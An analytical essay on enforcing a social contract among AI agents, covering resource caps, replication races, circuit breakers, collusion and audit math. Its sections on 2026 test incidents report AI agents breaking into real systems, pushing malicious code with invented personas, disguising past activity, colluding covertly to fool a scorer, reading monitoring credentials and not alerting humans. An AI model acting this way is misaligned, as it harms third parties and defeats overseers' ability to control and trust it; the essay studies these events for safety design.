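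c(1 − s) > ks, or s < c/(c + k)

If the others would commit half of what they have, the caps are as follows.

| Units needed to overcome one of the offender's | Largest safe share for one party |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

Omohundro also asked whether the side with more matter and energy always wins. It can lose if it fights badly. In a simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the First World War, the strength of a force grows with the square of its size. A party with 40 units loses to three opponents with 20 each if they fight together, because 60² is greater than 40². If it can fight them one at a time, it beats all three and has 20 units left (40² − 3 × 20² = 20²). A cap based on the others' total resources is therefore too high unless they have a credible plan to act together.

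Computing power is probably the most practical thing to cap, since large data centres are hard to hide and draw a lot of electricity. But a fixed cap loosens as software improves. If the computing needed for a given task halves every year, a party at the cap can do eight times as much work after three years. Money is easy to count but also easy to divide among companies, so a cap has to apply to whoever controls the companies. Weapons are the hardest to cap, because the limit for the worst of them has to be near zero and a laboratory or program that can be used for weapons may also have a peaceful use.

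Nobody can simply trust a party to measure itself, and its rivals have reason to exaggerate. Several inspectors from different camps could report separately, with the median as the official figure. But inspectors who see everything become powerful themselves. Omohundro's slides suggest "provably limited monitoring", which would collect only what the contract specifies. A crude version would be a sealed meter that reports a data centre's total electricity use but nothing about what its computers are working on.

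A cap has to take effect while the other parties can still enforce it. If a party holds 5 percent of resources and grows by 50 percent a year while everybody else grows by 5 percent, its share passes 14 percent in a little over three years. Caps bind only those who accept them or can be made to comply. A strict cap may leave the members too weak to resist a powerful outsider that ignores the contract, so it should either cover every actor strong enough to threaten the members or allow them to pool their strength.

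### Where attack is cheap

The last row of the table on shares is the most worrying. When stopping an attack takes a hundred times as many resources as making one, a party with 1 percent of resources is already too strong. If the ratio is 10,000, a cap on general resources would have to be so low that nobody could run a useful business under it.

The risk of a catastrophic attack grows with the number of parties, because one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of a million parties has a one in ten million chance of launching such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent a year and 63 percent over a decade. Copying a party therefore adds risk even if each copy is as peaceful as the original.

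Attackers can also choose the weakest target. In one of the test incidents described below, an AI model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. If one system in a thousand is easy to break into, a scan of 9,000 will almost certainly find at least one.

Some defences also take few resources. Encrypting data takes little computation, while breaking the encryption can take more than a thief could ever obtain. Omohundro's argument that weaker parties can protect themselves rests on this kind of asymmetry. Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, and they may be allowed to do so before attackers can. This works for software if owners fix the vulnerabilities quickly. Human bodies can't be updated in the same way, so an engineered disease could spread for months before a vaccine reached most people.

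Omohundro asked whether "built-in cooperation" is necessary. It probably is where an attack takes few resources and does permanent damage, unless the attack needs some scarce material that enforcers can control. Penalties come too late, and caps low enough to prevent the attack would also prevent ordinary life. The contract then depends on most of the capable parties not wanting to attack, and on keeping the means away from the rest.

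### A race between growth and response

An AI system can run out of control without an attacker. If the system and each of its copies make one new copy every hour, there are 1,024 copies after ten hours, counting the original. If the enforcers take another three hours to act, there are 8,192. A three-hour delay at any stage multiplies the number of copies by eight.

The delay can also decide whether the enforcers succeed at all. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour, and the enforcers can then shut down 500. If they start when there are 256 copies, the number rises to 512 and falls to 12, and they remove the rest an hour later. If they start one hour later, with 512 copies, the number rises to 1,024 and falls to 524, then rises to 1,048 and falls to 548, and it keeps growing from there.

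The effect of a delay in enforcement depends on its length relative to the time the copies take to double. If they doubled once a day, a three-hour delay would increase their number by only 9 percent. Limits that slow growth therefore do as much good as faster enforcement, and they are often easier to arrange. For example, if each new copy needs a separate approval, a system can grow no faster than the office grants approvals.

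The stock market had a runaway of this kind on 6 May 2010, when US prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager wanted to hedge its holdings by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts at first, then sold them and began trading them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

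If each contract the program sells leads to ten trades in the next minute, the program responds by selling 0.9 of a contract, and the effect dies away. If it leads to twenty trades, the program sells 1.8 contracts, and after five minutes its sales have grown nineteenfold. Sales grow when each contract leads to more than about eleven trades, a threshold that nobody who wrote one of these programs could have found by looking at that program alone.

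*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports an investigation by two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. According to a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), one trading program had sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, worth some 1.9 billion dollars, when an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving people time to enter, change or cancel orders. The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but by then the market was rising.

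The circuit breaker worked without anybody having to decide whether the crash was an accident or an attack. That was fortunate, because the official account later changed. The regulators found no manipulation in 2010, but five years later US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. How much his orders contributed is still disputed.

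However, the pause covered only one market, and some individual shares briefly traded for a penny. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a wider rule. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), if a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every US exchange.

### A slow drain

A circuit breaker responds to sudden movements, so it does nothing about a resource that runs down gradually. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one AI model a shared store of electricity that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full. Each agent used 10 kWh a night and produced 7.25 kWh a day, which left the group 11 kWh short per round. The store renewed fastest when half full and stopped renewing when empty. The researchers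 told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could harm the whole group. The agents could not talk, trade or see what the others took.

All three model families kept the store going when it could renew itself by 11 or more per round, but drained it when renewal peaked at 9.17. The store was effectively empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs, typically running out between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half, when the agents that had caused them needed the store themselves.

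Such a decline is easy to miss because the losses start small and become alarming only when little is left. In a simple calculation where the group always takes 11 and adds nothing, the store loses only 1.8 in the first round. It renews itself more slowly as it empties, so it loses 6.6 in the ninth round and is empty in the tenth.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the group would have kept the store going, as would selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 per round. Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.90 would have drained it much as the models did. This does not show that the models discount the future, since they may have misunderstood how the store renewed itself. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but not for GPT or Grok.

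The researchers tested no remedies, but a suitable quota can be calculated. If wear on the store is ignored, a renewal of 9.17 per round lets each agent take 2.29 instead of 2.75. The reduction is less than 5 percent of what an agent uses each night. But a fixed quota at that level leaves no margin for accidents. If one reduced the store to 20, the store would renew by only 8.15 per round, and the same quota would empty it. A safer quota would start lower and shrink with the store.

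Reserves are another remedy. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, the common treasury held 100 units, enough to cover the shortfall for the whole game. Most communities still failed, perhaps because nobody could draw on the treasury until the agents had passed a law allowing it. Ten of the eleven communities that survived kept all five members, whereas every community that survived because its agents reasoned for longer had removed at least one member. A reserve that pays out automatically, under rules agreed in advance, would avoid the need for a vote during a crisis.

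| Limit | What it does well | When it fails | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops sudden runaway, whatever the cause | The decline is too slow to trigger it | Trigger it on purpose to halt others |
| Quota | Protects a shared resource from slow overuse | The resource shrinks and the quota does not | Pose as several parties |
| Limit on replication | Gives enforcers more time | Copies run on hardware that nobody checks | Use someone else's hardware |
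| Required reserve | Keeps the parties alive during a shortage | The loss is larger than the reserve | Cause small emergencies until it is empty |

These limits compensate for one another's weaknesses. A reserve is most useful alongside a quota, because without a quota the parties may just use up the reserve sooner.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which it began after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had reached three real organisations through an internet connection that Anthropic and its testing partner thought was closed. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July, the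 day the review began, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected its own case sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. A second testing organisation reported similar behaviour on the day AISI published, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

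The table sets these cases beside the flash crash.

| Event | How long it ran first | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | About 13 minutes | The exchange's automatic pause |
| Malicious software package in an Anthropic test | About an hour | The package registry's automatic security |
| AISI's test runs | Up to three days | Staff, within an hour of an alert |
| Anthropic's other incidents | Until the run ended | No outside intervention |

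Detecting the problem took far longer than stopping it. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in the hour before the registry removed it. At that rate, 360 systems would have run it in a full day. AISI admits that its alert came from general monitoring of its network, not from anything designed to watch the test. It is now building monitors that can block an action as it happens, and it will require testers to justify internet access each time.

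The search for past incidents was also unreliable. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. It later attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If a developer with complete records needs weeks to decide whether its own system was mistaken or reckless, other parties cannot wait for an answer before responding. They can settle the question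 later, when they decide on damages or penalties.

The incidents also weaken the distinction between accidents and attacks. AISI found no sign that the agents had any goal beyond finishing their task. Yet when somebody challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, a capable agent with a harmless goal may look for ways around safeguards, so designers should plan for its mistakes as they would for attacks by an intelligent opponent.

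Relying on an agent's own restraint would be risky. One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the case from earlier points. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. At 30 percent per run, the chance of ten runs without such an action is under 3 percent.

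Monitors can share an agent's errors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. If all the enforcers on a panel rely on the suspect's own account, they have the same weakness as four enforcers running one model. At least some need evidence that the suspect did not write, such as the network traffic record that alerted AISI.

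## Preventing collusion among the parties

A price-fixing cartel works in the same way as a boycott of a cheating seller. In both, the members watch one another, value future dealings enough to give up a quick gain, and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. The folk theorem applies to both, so anything that makes it easier for parties to enforce a contract may also make it easier for some of them to conspire against the rest.

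A boycott protects everyone who trades under the rules, whereas a cartel profits at the expense of customers who never agreed to it. Omohundro accordingly wrote that a society "must prevent certain kinds of collusion". But an outsider often sees only that several parties acted together, and has to work out whether they were running a boycott or a cartel.

### When one cheat loses and two win

In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by breaking the contract alone, but two parties may still gain by breaking it together. Suppose A, B and C have a rule against seizing each other's property, and the payoffs depend on how many of them break it.

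| Parties that break the rule | Each rule-breaker gets | Each rule-keeper gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | – |

A party that breaks the rule alone gets 1 instead of 3, because the other two act against it even though doing so lowers their own payoffs. So no party has a reason to cheat alone. But if A and B break the rule together, they overpower C and get 4 each. Neither then has a reason to back out, because doing so would leave it with only 2.

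The economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston defined a stricter test in 1987. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can gain by changing its members' choices together under a stable plan. A plan is stable if no smaller group within the original group can gain by departing from it under a stable plan of its own.

The rule in the example fails this test. Once A and B have colluded against C, C does better by breaking the rule too and getting 1 instead of 0. The only coalition-proof outcome is for all three to break the rule and get 1 each.

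If the game repeats, A and B may foresee this. They would then compare getting 3 in every round with getting 4 once and 1 in every round after that, and they keep the rule if their discount factor δ is at least 1/3. But if they can shut C out for good, they get 4 in every round, and C is not protected however patient A and B are. In a contract between humans and AI systems, the humans might be in C's position.

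C is safer if the plotters can profit by betraying each other. Suppose a party can join the plot, report it before it succeeds, and receive a reward of 2, taken from the 3 that its partner forfeits. The reporter ends up with 5 and the partner with 0. Each plotter would rather report and get 5 than complete the plot and get 4, so the plot is no longer stable and the rule becomes coalition-proof.

### How many sellers can hold a price

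Cartels face the same problem of betrayal. Suppose n equal sellers agree on a high price that brings them a total profit of π per round, so each earns π/n. A seller who shaves its price slightly takes nearly all of π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything after that. Each seller does better by sticking to the agreement if

(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

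Two sellers can therefore hold the price if δ is at least 0.5, while ten need 0.9.

A new seller makes collusion harder to sustain. If it joins a cartel of two, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it stays out and undercuts the members, the cartel collapses. The risk of entry also weakens a cartel. Five sellers with a δ of 0.85 are above their threshold of 0.8, but a 10 percent chance per round that an outsider ends the cartel lowers their effective δ to 0.765, which is below the threshold. Entry should be cheap in a market of AI agents, which would help customers unless the entrants are copies of the incumbents.

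Hidden prices also weaken a cartel, because a cheat can go on taking the whole profit until the others notice. If that takes T rounds, the condition becomes

δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With a delay of four rounds, two sellers need a δ of 0.84 to sustain collusion, and ten need 0.974. But customers can't compare prices they can't see, and hiding conduct from a cartel usually hides it from honest enforcers too.

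Software makes collusion easier to sustain, because it can check and change prices so often that each round is very short. A firm that discounts the future by 20 percent a year has a discount factor δ of about 0.99997 per hour. If sellers reprice every hour, nearly 40,000 of them would be patient enough to hold a high price. At that speed, the temptation to cheat no longer prevents a cartel, but reaching an agreement is still an obstacle.

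A reward for reporting a cartel makes betraying it more profitable. In a two-seller market worth 100 per round, each seller earns 50 per round, so with a discount factor δ of 0.9 its place in the cartel is worth 500. A seller that undercuts the other and then reports the cartel gets 100 plus the reward, so the reward must exceed 400 to make betrayal worthwhile. With ten sellers, each earns 10 per round and its place in the cartel is worth only 100, so any reward is enough.

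If only the first cartel member to report receives a reward, each member has to consider that another might report first. If each of the two sellers thinks there is a 20 percent chance per round that the other will go to the authorities, a place in the cartel is worth 179 instead of 500, and a reward of 79 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Fining the seller that reports too late would lower the necessary reward further.

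### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple learning programs can sustain high prices without communicating. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and set prices in a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.95. Two sellers typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then rose back over several rounds. The average gain fell from 85 percent of the cartel's extra profit with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four, so collusion weakened but persisted as sellers were added.

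Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than most real markets would allow, but language models don't. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. The instructions contained nothing about collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. They rose higher when the prompt emphasized long-run profit than when it included a reminder that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The agents' written plans included the aim of avoiding a price war.

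Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that some apparent collusion comes from poor exploration, meaning that the pricing programs never properly tried lower prices. Customers lose as much as they would from strategic collusion, but a threat of punishment would do little to correct a program that has failed to learn.

Buyers can be harmed even when sellers have no dealings with one another. Affonso (2026) describes platforms and sellers that separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. An investigator who looked only for agreements between rival sellers would miss this.

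### A written ban compared with fines

Rivals can also collude by dividing a market between them. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), two language-model agents ran firms that made the same two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents chose quantities (Cournot competition), and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total number of units. The agents could not talk to each other and did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds. In all ten reported runs of this setting, each firm came to dominate the market for the good it could make more cheaply.

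The gain from dividing the market follows from these figures. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. Division is therefore worth about 356 a round to each firm. (This calculation and those below that use it are not in the published studies.)

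*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to test two remedies. In one condition, each agent's prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In another, ordinary software monitored the market's public data for signs of division and applied a published schedule of penalties. These began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and ended with suspension from the market. An agent could earn relief from fines by competing again. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

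| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average score, pairs of the same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average score, pairs of different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The written ban made hardly any difference overall. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score for all six pairings.

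Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference by deterrence, which requires the penalty multiplied by its probability to match the gain from collusion. With a gain of 356 and a profit of 1,800 per round, a 35 percent fine costs 630, so it deters collusion if the probability of a penalty is above 56 percent. The threshold falls to 26 percent for a 75 percent fine and 20 percent for a fine of the entire profit.

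The software issued 427 fines and 303 warnings. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first action came in about the fifth round on average. Many agents evidently tried to divide the market and changed course only after a penalty. Stopping agents only after they break a rule may be good enough when the rule is about prices, but it would be a poor result if the rule prohibited something irreversible.

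The experiment gives good evidence that penalties change behaviour, but weaker evidence that customers benefit. The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each market is, compared with normal competition, but it does not measure prices. Lin's agents often settled near quantities of 80 and 5. If those are units, the price would be 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3, yet the run would count as severe collusion. Total profits were 16 percent lower with penalties than with no rules, but the fines account for some of that fall.

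The software also looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score the runs, so an agent that learned to stay just under the limits would score well without competing properly. For example, an agent could regain good standing only when its market's concentration was below a set limit, but a market split 77 to 23 would have met that limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

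The comparison also does not isolate the effect of fines. The agents who faced penalties received a new notice in every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would have shown the effect of the notices alone. The researchers also supplied the software that imposed the penalties, so the firms did not have to organise or pay for enforcement.

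### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents colluded outside any economic game. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

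Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had seen an earlier version of the message board more than six weeks before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with the other organisations' accounts.

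| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software service | It replaced the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
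| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It locked out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | It stopped the test and disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. For several days, neither company knew that Hugging Face's evidence of an attack was connected to OpenAI's evidence of a conspiracy.

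Some people at OpenAI knew about the message board, but when the company repaired the software service in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the board existed or that it mattered. They fixed the flaw that the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another.

That reason was a common interest in fooling the automated scorer. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks could succeed only by fooling the scorer, and a method that worked for one would work for all. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. They thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, so they could have got full marks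 with a simple cheat that they already had.

The group fits the model of a cartel poorly. Agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success but would give the others useful information, occasionally after other agents pressed them to. A reward that would break up a selfish cartel might not tempt agents like these. Self-interest was still present, however. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 wanted information about the scorer and only 21 mentioned helping their peers.

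While they broke into someone else's computers, the agents developed a small social contract of their own, and the group could evidently enforce some rules on its members. They assigned tasks, asked one another to hold off using shared equipment and recognised vetoes. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures and signed 429 messages. The coordination was sometimes poor, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

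No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found no attempts to do so and between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that noticed a leaked key raised an urgent alarm, but to the message board rather than to a human. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the board at the time joined in.

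These findings are provisional. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were running that model. The investigators caught it making errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. Claims about motives are therefore less reliable than the message count, which is fairly reliable.

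### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost to useful cooperation | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Members are less likely to share a flaw | More systems to maintain | None |
| Separate roles | A plot needs members in several places | Slower decisions | Investigators have to share information |
| Rewards for reporting | Members have reason to distrust one another | Honest partners may share less | Private dealings reach investigators |
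| Limits on private channels | Harder to plan in secret | Harder to solve problems together | High if somebody reads the messages |

Using different models protects a group of enforcers from shared failures, but the evidence that it prevents collusion is poor. Systems that reason differently can still collude if they would benefit from the same plan. *Institutional AI* found that pairs of different models divided the market about as often as pairs of the same model. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran an unreleased model, and they worked alongside agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models came from one company, so this is a weak test of whether using different models prevents collusion.

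Separating roles looks more promising, provided that the parties under supervision cannot gain access to the supervisors or their credentials. The software that issued fines in *Institutional AI* had no stake in the market and could impose only the penalties on a published list. By contrast, Axios reported that OpenAI's agents got into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

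OpenAI now plans several independent layers of control, as well as monitors that read the agents' reasoning. It says in hindsight that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The more important change may be OpenAI's new default that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

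Pausing by default wastes time when most alerts are false, and most reports of collusion may be false too. Suppose 1 in 100 groups of agents is colluding, and reporters flag 90 percent of the groups that collude and 2 percent of those that don't. Out of 10,000 groups, they flag 90 guilty ones and 198 innocent ones, so more than two thirds of the reports are wrong. A report should therefore lead to an investigation and perhaps a short pause, but not a penalty. Anyone who pays for reports must pay only for those that turn out to be true, or agents will earn more by accusing their partners than by working with them.

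A simple way to report would still have helped in July, because it could have addressed two of the reasons the agents gave for staying silent. Developers could give each agent a contact and make reporting part of its task. It is unclear whether agents would use it, because most of them joined in willingly.

Limits on communication cannot prevent collusion that needs no messages. Lin's agents had no private channel and divided their market by watching what each other produced. Such limits can also prevent honest work. In Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, a professor's agent tried to schedule a meeting with the agents of seven teaching assistants. It failed in all ten runs when it kept each conversation separate, as a strict privacy rule might require, and succeeded in nine when it could draw on all its conversations at once. But in a related test,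 the same access led it to send students updates about meetings that had nothing to do with them.

Leaving each agent to protect itself is not enough either. Chugh and colleagues also had several students' agents each ask about the professor's availability on a different weekday. Each request looked harmless, but in some runs the combined answers revealed the professor's calendar for the week. The professor's agent could not tell from any one conversation that the students were working together. The researchers therefore want shared services that block invalid messages, help agents recognise bad ones and investigate afterwards. The operators of those services will see more of everyone's dealings than any of the parties does.

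How much an overseer needs to see depends on the rule being enforced. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to exchange any messages, so an overseer could have caught them by counting messages, without reading any. In a market where agents may talk freely, a message count is very weak evidence of collusion. An overseer there can either read private messages or judge by results such as prices. Prices are already public, but the experiments show that they can rise without any agreement.

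## Detecting and deterring deception

An overseer can judge a market by its prices because they are public. Most of what a party says about its actions, goals and identity is harder to verify, so the other parties have to decide how often to check.

Suppose a lie brings a party a gain g if nobody finds out. If an auditor does find out, the party loses the gain and pays a penalty P. When auditors check a share p of all statements and recognise every lie they check, a lie is worth (1 − p)g − pP on average. It stops paying when

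p > g/(g + P)

If a lie gains 10 and the penalty is 40, auditors have to check more than 20 percent of statements to deter lying, or more than 25 percent if the liar keeps the gain when caught. If the gain is 1,000, the penalty is still 40 and the liar loses the gain when caught, the threshold is about 96 percent, so auditors have to check nearly every high-stakes statement.

A ban is a weak penalty for an AI agent, because the agent can return as a copy with new credentials. If registering the copy costs 2 and the owner loses nothing else, P is 2, and auditors would have to check 83 percent of statements to deter a lie worth 10. Identity checks that trace the copy to its owner raise the penalty, as does a deposit that the owner forfeits. Probation also raises it. If new agents earn 1 less per round for their first 40 rounds, a patient owner who discards an established agent loses about 40.

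### False accusations

Like reports of collusion, audits can flag more innocent agents than guilty ones when offenders are rare. If 100 of 10,000 agents are deceivers, a test that catches 95 percent of deceivers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest agents will flag 95 deceivers and 99 honest agents.

| Deceivers among 10,000 agents | Guilty agents accused | Innocent agents accused | Innocent share of the accused |
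|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

If audits deter most deceivers, most of the agents accused by the same test will be innocent. A contract therefore needs more careful procedures as it becomes more successful, even though they seem less necessary.

Punishing every flagged agent would also weaken deterrence, because honest agents could be penalized too. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 40 and this test, auditors have to check 21 percent of statements to deter lying. If the test wrongly flagged 30 percent of honest agents, auditors would have to check 28 percent.

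A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the 194 flagged agents, would flag about 90 guilty agents and one innocent one. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes, as with a panel of enforcers. Copies of the same model are also a risk, because a habit they share could get 500 honest agents accused at once.

An agent accused of deception, or its owner, needs to see the evidence and have a chance to explain it. Whoever decides the case should rely on something besides the test that flagged the agent. Until the case is decided, enforcers can hold a disputed payment or suspend a permission, since they can reverse both. They should not delete an agent's weights based on a flag alone.

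### Reading the other party's program

Omohundro hoped that parties could avoid some of this guesswork by opening themselves to inspection. His slides list "revealable source code and utility functions" among the technologies for a social contract. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much a party wants them. If B can read the program that decides A's actions, B does not have to rely on what A says it will do.

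*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once can be solved if each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts. Players A and B can both keep the rule by submitting identical programs that keep it if the other program is the same and break it otherwise.

The payoffs are the same as before, with 3 each if both keep the rule, 1 each if both break it, and 5 and 0 if only one does. The two programs match, so each player gets 3. If A hands in anything else, B's program breaks the rule and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, and their patience doesn't matter because there is no second round. However, like the folk theorem, the method can support outcomes that are bad for one player.

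The match has to be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python, which would break the rule against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a more robust program that simulates how the other would act against it and does the same, much like tit for tat in a repeated game. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each sometimes cooperates without running the simulation. If it does so 5 percent of the time, a program that always breaks the rule gets an average of 1.2 against it, still far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

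A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what another program will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that do this. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, while CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Both stop searching once they have tried every proof up to a certain length.

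If the length limit is large enough, two DUPOCs both find a proof and cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty surveyed, some 95 percent expected the search for a proof to fail.

This happens because both programs would find any short proof of cooperation and cooperate, making its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Critch and colleagues used a version for proofs of limited length. Two CUPODs defect for the same reason, since a short proof of defection would also make its own conclusion true.

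Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two kinds of program meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, at least in the proof system they used. The table gives the payoffs to the player who submits the program on the left.

| | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 3 | 5 |
| CUPOD | 0 | 1 |

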